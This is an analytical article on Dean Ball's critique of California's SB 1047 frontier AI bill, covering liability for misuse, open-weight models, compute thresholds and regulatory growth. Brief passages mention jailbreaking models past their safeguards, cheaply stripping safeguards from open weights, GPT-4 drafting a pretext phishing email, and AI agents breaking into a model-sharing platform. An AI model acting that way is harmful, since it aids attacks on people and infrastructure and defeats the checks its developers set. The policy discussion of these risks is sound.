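# Dean Ball's 2024 critique of California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

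## The bill and its critic

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm from, for example, a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

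Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposed the bill from the week of its introduction. He argued that it would make developers responsible for crimes others committed with their models, and that this would nearly end the free release of the most capable models. He also expected the bill's new regulator to enforce safety standards that did not yet exist and to yield to political pressure in enforcing them. Wiener amended the bill heavily over the summer, but Ball still called the final text fundamentally flawed.

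### Ball's background and approach

In his first post on SB 1047, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball noted that he analysed state and local policy for a living, was not a lawyer, and was not writing on behalf of his employer, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. His newsletter, Hyperdimensional, had grown out of a grant to write a column on AI, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat. The newsletter was still new, and its *Sitemap* for 2024 lists only five posts between the welcome note and the post on SB 1047. By the end of April, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University listed him as a research fellow in its profile *Dean Ball*.

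Ball supported some regulation of AI. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, a reply to an AI writer who had criticised his first post, he said he favoured reporting requirements for frontier models (the most advanced ones) and mandatory safety and reliability standards for models in specific industries. He also said he read legislation on the assumption that officials would, or at least could, enforce the text more or less to the letter. Mowshowitz thought this led to alarming conclusions that no court or agency would ever reach, and much of their quarrel came from that difference.

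Ball objected to SB 1047 because it regulated AI models themselves. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) sorted AI policy into three approaches. Model-based regulation sets rules for an AI model, whatever people use it for. Use-based regulation sets new rules for each field in which people use AI, such as classrooms or insurance. Conduct-based regulation relies on existing law about what people do, with changes where that law proves too burdensome or does not cover a new crime. SB 1047 was the leading American example of the model-based approach, and Ball preferred to start with conduct-based regulation.

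### Which models the bill covered

The bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models", which it defined mainly by the computing power used to train them. The threshold was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplications. The total used in a training run is a rough gauge of how capable the resulting model will be. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same threshold for reports to the federal government. Wiener (2024) told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25, a tenth as much. He argued that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs about much larger ones. Crossing the threshold was therefore a reason to test a model but did not establish that it was dangerous.

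The February text also covered models below the compute threshold if they had similar performance on common benchmarks, or "similar general capability" even with lower benchmark scores. Ball objected that this could bring an efficient start-up under the bill. The Senate committee, which was friendly to the bill, also found the benchmark wording unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June the bill no longer included these provisions, and a covered model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing.

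Fine-tuning made it harder to define what the bill covered. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can also use fine-tuning to remove the developer's safeguards. Legislators therefore had to decide whether the original developer or the fine-tuner was responsible for the altered copy, and their answer changed with each major version of the bill.

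### Duties before training and before release

The early version of the bill offered developers two paths, depending on whether they could make a "positive safety determination" before training began. To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modification by others.

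A hazardous capability was the capacity to enable any of four kinds of harm where that harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
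- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer who could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties. By May the bill's term for this path was the "limited duty exemption", which Ball used in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*. The March text protected a developer who made the determination in good faith but was wrong, if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

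Before training a model, a developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and follow federal and state guidance and industry best practice. The developer also had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

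After training, the developer had to run the tests in the protocol. If the results supported a positive determination, it could then certify the model. If they did not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against critical harm, including harm from copies that others had modified, and only if no unreasonable risk remained. It then had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

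The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model had the full set of duties. The committee's analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) also clarified that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The August amendments let developers specify their tests before deployment instead of before training, and required them to publish redacted versions of their protocols.

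### Enforcement and the standard of care

The Attorney General could sue a developer who broke these rules. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Courts could also issue injunctions and award damages, and the earlier versions of the bill expressly allowed them to order the model deleted.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' certificates, issue safety guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. As introduced, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* let the division fund itself through fees. The division had no power to license models, as the Assembly committee stressed in response to critics who called the bill a licensing regime.

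The August text of SB 1047 adopted "reasonable care", the language of negligence, as the standard for developers. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. California's Civil Code already imposes this rule on everyone, including AI developers. The bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and of its investigation of risks. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball feared that juries would turn this standard into strict liability in practice, though the bill's wording pointed to negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every sensible precaution.

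### Data centres, audits, whistleblowers and CalCompute

SB 1047 also regulated companies that rent out computing power. Operators of large clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, record its business purpose, assess whether it meant to train one, and keep the records for seven years. They also had to be able to shut down the resources involved. The rules covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

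The June version required developers to get a certificate from an outside auditor starting in 2028. In August the legislature made the state's rules for auditors binding and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent what they find. Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from taking evidence of violations to the Attorney General or punish them for doing so. The bill also started the process of creating CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for research, including research on AI safety.

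These provisions drew far less attention than liability. Ball thought this was a sign that the bill was trying to do too much, and he said after the veto that the data centre rules had "barely warranted discussion".

### The sponsors' case

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

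Supporters argued that if the next generation of models might help someone build a biological weapon, developers should check before release, since nobody can undo such an attack. In their view, commercial pressure discourages these checks, and voluntary promises do not bind companies when a rival is about to release first. The burden also looked modest to them, because the bill covered only very expensive models and, as the Assembly committee noted, called for risk assessments that leading developers already claimed to perform. Economic Security California Action (2024) also wanted to steer AI towards public benefit and away from the profits of a few large companies, mainly through CalCompute.

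In the findings that open the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the California Legislature praised the state's lead in AI and looked forward to advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Ball was more suspicious of the bill's sponsors. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that many people in its wider movement regarded open-weight AI as a threat to all life. These claims, if true, bear on the sponsors' motives but don't settle whether the bill's duties were sensible.

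The more important disagreement was about evidence. The Senate committee quoted a think tank's warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if legislators waited for concrete harm. Ball argued that public policy "should react to known facts" and that forecasts by eminent researchers were not enough. In the August post, he conceded that if models were already so dangerous that releasing them untested was wildly irresponsible, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest-touch remedies available, but he denied that this was the case in 2024.

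### Three versions of the text

The bill passed the Senate on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions from June onwards, before the enrolled text of 3 September. A criticism that was accurate in February could therefore be out of date by August. The table compares the bill as introduced, the version before the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, and the final text. For the August changes, it draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, one of the bill's advocates.

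| | February | June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar benchmark performance, or "similar general capability" | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing; regulator resets the FLOP figure from 2027 | Same two tests; Government Operations Agency resets the FLOP figure |
| Fine-tunes | Derivative models need no safety determination of their own; no numerical line | Covered model in its own right from 3 × 10^25 FLOP; below that, a derivative of the original | No duties for a fine-tuner who spends under $10 million on computing; no agency can change that figure |
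| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" against the same risk |
| Perjury | Attaches to the safety determination | Attaches to certificates of compliance | Gone; existing law on false documents applies |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No division; nine-member Board of Frontier Models oversees the agency's work |
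| Shutdown duty | Ability to shut down the model, unless the developer has certified it as safe | Ability to halt training, the model and any derivatives the developer controls | Same ability; shutdown no longer a named court remedy |

### Ball's main writings on the bill

- Week of 7 February 2024: *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a close reading of the text as introduced.
- April 2024: *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a short note on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about guaranteeing a general-purpose tool against misuse.
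- 17 June 2024: *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, a case for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.
- The same week in June: *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, on how interest groups could capture a regulator of AI models.
- August 2024, after the amendments of 15 August: *SB 1047 is Amended*, his verdict on the final text.
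- 30 September 2024: *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which welcomed the veto and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces.

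## Liability for misuse and the effect on open-weight models

Ball objected to SB 1047 mainly because it would hold developers liable for crimes other people committed with their models. His February post on Hyperdimensional pointed out that a language model can help with almost any task, including the mundane parts of a crime. Whether that help leads to disaster depends on things the developer does not control, such as how well a water plant protects its passwords. Criminals can also disguise malicious requests as routine office work, so these requests often can't be identified from what the model is given.

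The bill's timing made the problem worse because a developer seeking the positive safety determination had to assess a model before training it. Ball accepted that developers can predict rough benchmark scores before training, but models often have specific abilities that nobody predicted. Developers of open-weight models (Ball usually wrote "open source") also had to account for people who would later remove the safeguards. He doubted that anyone could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability under those conditions.

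Most of these premises are sound. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought that if a model was worth training, its developer probably could not know in advance that it was safe. But Ball's conclusion assumed a stricter duty than the bill contained. On Marginal Revolution in April, he wrote that developers had to "guarantee" the absence of hazardous capabilities, when the bill required them only to reasonably exclude such capabilities. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that a later version required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers still had to guess what a court would find reasonable, which was a real burden, but a smaller one than proving that a model had no hazardous capabilities.

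Ball also thought governments should focus on other steps in a crime. The harms the bill covered were already illegal, and he told a reader that making a biological weapon requires manufacturing, which governments can police more effectively than they can police software.

### The comparison with computer makers

Ball observed in February that every cybercrime requires a computer, yet Apple could not guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm. In April he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail over their customers' crimes. In an August post on Hyperdimensional, he imagined a law, passed around the launch of the Macintosh in 1984, that made manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He thought everyone would agree that such a law would have left the industry worse off.

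The comparison works well for general-purpose tools. Apple does not know what its customers will do with a laptop, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot watch the people who download them. Ball later listed technologies that had developed under limited liability, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and most software, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025). The list fits his view, but it cannot show how those industries would have fared under ordinary liability.

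Ball's comparison with the personal computer is weaker on the bill's scope. A closer parallel would be a 1984 law that exempted the Macintosh and applied only to the few most powerful supercomputers, and only to disasters that would have been much harder to cause with an ordinary machine. Ball's imaginary law also made manufacturers pay for any major harm, while the August text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care. He acknowledged that AI might be "nothing like the computer". If future models could give an amateur the abilities of a weapons expert, the history of the personal computer would be of little use in deciding how to regulate them.

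### The phishing email

Ball gave the example of a hacker with poor English who tells GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs an email asking all employees to reset their passwords. Ball tried this, and GPT-4 wrote the email. The hacker would still have to create the malicious link and fake the sender's address. In April, Ball said that an email like this would "quite possibly" count as a hazardous use under the bill.

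Ball noted that GPT-4 may have fallen below the compute threshold, but even if a covered model had written the email, the email alone would not have exposed its developer to liability under the February text. The cyberattack had to cause at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones, and an attack on a single plant would rarely do that. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and this hacker could have copied a real password notice, asked a fluent friend or used a smaller model.

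However, the developer had to assess everything the model might be able to do, and a model that wrote thousands of convincing emails could make a large attack easier. Mowshowitz found the bill's wording flawed because it compared the harm with a world in which the criminal had no covered model. Ordinary help with office work might therefore count even if a safe rival model offered the same help. He proposed comparing the harm with what criminals could do using covered models already known to be safe.

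Another critic, Quintin Pope, cited the FBI's estimate of about $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses for 2023. He argued that if 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, it would be involved in more than $500 million of damage a year. Mowshowitz replied that $500 million of ordinary fraud would not count under the bill, because the damage had to come from attacks on critical infrastructure, from a model committing crimes on its own, or from something comparably severe. He thought many smaller incidents, such as malware emails, might meet that last condition, but only if they added up to billions of dollars of harm that would not have happened without the model.

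By the summer, the bill excluded harms caused by information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. That probably protected the developer in Ball's example, since anyone can find a template for a password notice, though a lawyer might have argued that a tailored email is more than information. When a reader told Ball that the exclusion covered his example, he agreed that the bill had improved a great deal but still objected to its unclear standards and unpredictable liability.

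The August amendments narrowed the exclusion to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would therefore fall outside the exclusion. The LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* objected that tort law seems to assume the ordinary person knows very little, perhaps not even the basics of computing. The exclusion would cover the phishing email even on that view, because asking colleagues to reset their passwords takes no technical knowledge.

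The final definition of critical harm made liability in this example even less likely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for doing so, and if it led to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. An email asking staff to reset their passwords is neither an attack by the model nor a set of instructions for one. The developer would almost certainly not have been held liable, because the Attorney General would have had to rely on the catch-all for other grave harms and show both that the email materially enabled the disaster and that the developer had broken its duties under the bill.

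Ball had a stronger example by then. Users could jailbreak nearly any model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards and explaining how to attack infrastructure. He wrote as if the instructions themselves were a critical harm, but the bill counted only the resulting damage. Developers would still have had to judge whether such answers created an unreasonable risk, and Ball was right that courts would decide which instructions counted as "precise".

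### Perjury and the optional exemption

In February, Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", even if the developer had no part in the harm. This misstated California's perjury law. Brookings quoted the rule that a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating as true something they know is false. Wiener told investors who made similar claims that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) listed the bill's leniency towards honest errors as a weakness.

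In a milder and more plausible version of Ball's worry, someone who signs a statement on a question that divides experts may fear that a prosecutor will later treat their private doubts as knowledge that the statement was false. Brookings reported warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury provision. But such cases are rare, and Mowshowitz found only nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, though Brookings thought this might make little practical difference.

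Mowshowitz also replied that developers did not have to sign the certificate, because the safety determination only exempted them from the bill's other duties. A developer without the exemption could still train its model and, with reasonable safeguards, release it. He was surprised that the bill allowed release and worried that it was too lax.

Ball acknowledged that developers could train models without certifying them, but he wrote that such models would exist "under the thumb of the State of California" and that the rules for releasing them made open release impossible. He presented the duty to prevent misuse as absolute, omitting the words "reasonable safeguards" that introduced it. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the bill did not require developers to guarantee safety before training a model. Whether an open-weight developer could ever provide adequate safeguards was a harder question,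 which remained after the exemption was removed from the bill.

### Reasonable care and strict liability

By August, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Ball expected this to become "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open models. There were no settled safety standards for frontier models, so a jury would have little basis for judging a developer's conduct. He expected state guidelines to become "de facto rules" instead. A good safety protocol would not guarantee that a developer avoided liability, because courts could weigh it alongside other evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had proposed amendments that Ball read as giving the protocol much more weight. In October he added that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

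These points show that verdicts would have been hard to predict, but not that developers would have lost in court regardless of their precautions. That would require juries to infer carelessness from the size of a disaster, which is possible, but Ball did not argue this in any detail.

The final text also gave courts more direction than his account suggests. It listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
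- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

The California Legislature made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive" in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a better protocol than its rivals would have had strong evidence in its favour but no immunity. The bill also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

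Mowshowitz replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care, unlike strict liability, weighs the burden of a precaution against its benefit. Developers only had to "consider" state guidance. He took "materially" to mean that the model had to make a significant difference to the outcome. Ball's objection had some merit because the bill did not define the phrase, but Calvin similarly explained that a developer was not responsible if a criminal could have built a dangerous model just as easily without the developer's model.

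Ball's position softened after the veto. He said on a podcast that publishing safety plans would have helped to clarify the standard (transcript in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from February 2025, he admitted that he had shared the general confusion about liability during the SB 1047 debate. He now described reasonable care as "much more lenient" than strict liability, which is hard to reconcile with his August claim.

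The same essay contains his best evidence for distrusting juries. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the product unlikely to cause cancer. The award fell to $21 million on appeal. The verdict shows that juries may reject an expert regulator's judgement, but one case about a chemical is not enough to predict how they would treat AI developers.

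#### What tort law already required

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thought the bill changed less than either side supposed. He told Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and supporter of the bill, that the duty to take reasonable care already applied to AI developers "just like everyone else". Marcus's *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* quotes his view that SB 1047 mostly clarified existing tort law, which covers the civil wrongs for which victims can sue. The clarification was useful because tort law cannot deter people who do not know that it applies to them.

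Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) had set out the law more fully in May, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They imagined a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal who uses it to write a computer worm he could not have written otherwise. They thought the company might plausibly be liable under existing law, but they were much less sure about misuse than about the general duty of care. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's crime was unforeseeable. In some cases they have also protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability for misuse that was foreseeable.

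Ramakrishnan's point is therefore strongest on the standard of care, which SB 1047 borrowed from existing law. The bill would have changed the law more on misuse, by expressly requiring developers to guard against harm that their models enabled others to cause and by letting the Attorney General sue over violations. Ball was right that this mattered, even though the duty fell well short of strict liability.

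Weil wanted strict liability, which he thought SB 1047 failed to provide. He was writing in May, when the bill still used the more demanding "reasonable assurance" standard. Even under that standard, he thought the state would struggle to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody had yet thought of a better one. He argued that developers should pay for the harm their models cause even when no one can identify a mistake, because otherwise they keep the profits of a risky activity while the public bears part of the cost. He also suggested compulsory insurance, since a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer long before it had compensated the victims.

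Existing law offers some basis for holding AI developers strictly liable. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil argued that training the largest models should count as one. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought this conceivable but noted that courts are reluctant to extend the category. Marcus feared that very rich companies would "make mincemeat" of the reasonable care standard. People who wanted tougher rules would have had much less reason to object if that standard had amounted to strict liability.

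In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan himself later called tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. He wanted government bodies or neutral experts to investigate the risks in advance.

### Open-weight models

Ball narrowed his claims about open-weight models over the year. In February he wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the United States. In April he said it could make open release "nearly impossible" at the frontier. By August he was calling the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and stressing that he meant future frontier models. In October he said he could not see how the bill was compatible with open versions of systems "dramatically more capable" than current ones, perhaps three or four years away.

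The February claim was wrong because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the bill covered no open model then available. He thought only the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta was still preparing, might reach the threshold soon. Most new open models were also fine-tunes of existing ones, and the fine-tuners had no duties under the bill. This did not help the companies that trained the original models, though, and the fine-tuners depended on them.

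The final thresholds limited the effect further. They excluded any open-weight model trained with less than $100 million of computing, however capable it was. The direct burden would have fallen on companies willing to spend more than that and then give the weights away. Ball named Meta as the most prominent such company and possibly the only one in the long term.

#### Shutting down copies

Several critics said the shutdown duty alone would end open release, because a developer cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. Mowshowitz replied that even the early text covered only copies within a person's "custody, control, or possession". The June text was less clear because it limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings thought this might have caused honest confusion. The August text applied the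 limit to both covered models and derivatives.

In an October conversation hosted by Alan Rozenshtein, Ball said the drafters had removed the shutdown requirement for open models. Kevin Frazier, a fellow guest, added that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would become a developer and need a shutdown capability too. That duty also covered only copies the fine-tuner controlled. Mowshowitz saw an exemption for open models rather than an attack on them, and thought it might prove dangerous because nobody could recall a harmful model after its release.

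#### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Ball's lasting objection concerned the bill's reasonable care requirement. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what users ask for and block some of it. Meta cannot do this once people have downloaded its weights. According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An open-weight developer therefore has to assume that some users will have the model without its safeguards, and judge whether it would still be safe enough.

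Mowshowitz understood the bill to hold the original developer responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. Yet the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within the compute limit. Read literally, the definition left out the $2.50 fine-tune that removes the safeguards. This omission probably would not have helped a careless developer much, because the bill separately required safety protocols to address later modifications, including fine-tuning, and a court could still find that releasing the original model had materially enabled the harm.

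The most capable models could have remained open under this rule only if they lacked dangerous abilities even without safeguards, or added little to what criminals could already do. Mowshowitz accepted this consequence. If Meta could not release a model without negligently creating a risk of catastrophe, he wrote, it needed "a new business model". Weil also thought that access restrictions made sense for a model that its developer could not confidently call safe in the wrong hands. Both largely agreed with Ball on this point about what the bill might do, but disagreed with him about whether it would be bad.

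Ball thought the bill ignored the drawbacks of caution. Making a model harder to misuse after fine-tuning might also make it perform worse, and the bill did not specify how to weigh the two. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care already involves weighing drawbacks against benefits. Ball also objected that developers had to tell the Attorney General each year how their safety protocols might fall short. He said that for an open-weight developer, this amounted to admitting in writing that its models were less secure than closed ones, and that others "can and will" use the admission against it.

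Open-weight developers still faced legal risk after the bill was vetoed. Brookings observed that SB 1047 mattered for open release only to the extent that tort law did not already impose a similar duty. Courts had not settled when a developer must pay for someone else's misuse of its model, so a company like Meta would face much the same uncertainty without the bill.

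## Compute thresholds, the Frontier Model Division and state power

In February, in his first Hyperdimensional post about the bill, Ball objected to its benchmark clause, which applied regardless of how much computing a model had used. He pointed out that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that almost every week a new open model matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. A start-up whose smaller model matched one trained with 10^26 FLOP would have taken on the same duties as Google.

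The clause's reach depended on its reference to computing power used "in 2024". Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* took the benchmark to be the performance achievable with 10^26 FLOP in that year. On that reading, the benchmark would have stayed fixed while training methods improved. Start-ups had little to fear at first, but small companies could have reached it cheaply within a few years, so Ball was right about the clause's eventual effect.

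### The $100 million test

By June, the $100 million cost test had replaced the clause. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz thought this made it clear that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies. He rejected the idea that anyone spending that much could still claim to be the "little guy".

The cost test also kept the bill from covering ordinary models as computing became cheaper, but it made coverage depend on the market price of computing. On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The bill would cover that run at $2 an hour, when it costs $139 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, when it costs $97 million.

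The speed and prices in this example are illustrative, but the total is realistic. The law firm Foley (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million in July 2024. It also estimated that the largest training run up to then, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used half that many operations.

A modest fall in prices would therefore have made the dollar figure determine which models the law covered. The state could have reset the FLOP figure from 2027, but once a run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering that figure would not have brought more models under the law, because smaller runs would have cost even less at the same price per operation.

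### Models that think before answering

OpenAI released its first o1 models in mid-September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. In the October conversation with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball described o1 as essentially GPT-4 with new training to reason before answering. It might spend ten seconds or two minutes on a question and write thousands of words the user never saw. Giving the model more time improved its answers without making it bigger.

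A threshold based on training compute misses this kind of improvement. Ball said the o1 models did not appear to meet the bill's test, although they had the best benchmark results on the market. In 2025 he acknowledged disagreement over whether the bill would have covered the full-size o1, but he still thought the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) also listed computing at the time of use as a loophole in compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning, using one model to train another, and expanding an existing model.

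Later evidence strongly supports Ball on this point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure included the later stages of training. Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the bill's threshold, as a commenter there observed, but SB 1047 would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

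In February, Ball objected to the bill's benchmark clause, which covered models based on performance as well as computing power. Eight months later, he faulted the computing threshold for missing capable models. The benchmark clause would have covered those models, because a leading model of 2026 easily matches the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The two objections are compatible, because the clause would also have covered cheap models from small companies, and nobody had settled which benchmarks counted. Together, though, they count against almost any test based on the model itself.

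### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposed that any law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations. They thought training compute was becoming a poor and hard-to-measure proxy for danger, though they did not object to rough proxies, which the law routinely uses.

Developers had once used about 99 percent of their training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent. It was unclear whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or work lost when a run crashed and restarted. Two states could count compute differently, so the same model could fall under the law in one state but not in the other. Developers would also have a reason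 to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan added that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together and create a danger that none of them posed alone.

They compared frontier AI with banking. Bank regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve each drug separately because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

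Their sample text covered any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. This would spare start-ups, which Ball had worried about in February 2024, and would cover a large developer even if each of its models used little computing power. Legislators would also have to update it less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

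The proposal also has gaps. It would not cover a smaller company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and lawyers could argue over which spending counted as advanced AI research. It still fits the evidence from 2026 better than SB 1047's threshold does. It also marked a considerable shift for Ball, who in 2024 had preferred conduct-based regulation and now accepted that frontier developers might need their own rules. He and Ramakrishnan did not say what those rules should require.

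Anthropic has since proposed combining the two kinds of test. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He added that the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a model-sharing platform, had fallen outside regulation because of this threshold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

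### How a narrow regulator could grow

Ball objected mainly to what the Frontier Model Division would become over ten or twenty years. He set out the argument in June 2024 in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* on Hyperdimensional, using the Division as a template for any regulator of AI models. He assumed that AI would threaten the livelihoods of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups could pressure regulators directly or through elected officials.

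SB 1047 would create the Frontier Model Division to prevent AI catastrophes. If AI-enabled attacks became common, the FBI and other agencies would investigate them and the Attorney General would sue the developers. If attacks remained rare, the division's staff would have very little to do, since they would receive safety certificates but have no power to approve models. Ball expected them to look for other ways to prove their worth.

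Meanwhile, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff. The teachers' unions, among the most powerful groups in Californian politics, demand action. Ball expected large general-purpose models to outperform specialised ones, so the children would probably use the same models the agency oversees. Legislators start asking the agency's staff whether those models are biased or follow the state curriculum.

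The staff have no authority over those questions, but they do have the developers' safety filings. Experts disagree about good safety practice, so an official who wants to fault a filing usually can. The agency might send a stern letter, or the state might demand a company's internal records or take it to court. In the next session, grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

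The Division could have widened the bill's coverage more easily through fine-tunes. The June text applied the $100 million test to original models but set no minimum cost for fine-tunes, and Ball read it as letting the Division change the compute threshold for fine-tunes at will. He saw nothing to stop the Division from setting that threshold so low that it covered almost any model used in education or legal services. The $10 million floor added in August removed this danger. Most companies adapting a model for schools would have been outside the regulator's reach, though the developer of the original model would still have been subject to it.

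#### Replies to the argument

Ball's story is plausible, but he gave no example of an agency that had developed this way, and several steps in his story would have been difficult under the final bill. The state's guidance would not have been binding. Raising or lowering the $100 million and $10 million figures would have required a new law, and a legislature willing to pass one would not need a specialised agency to regulate AI in schools.

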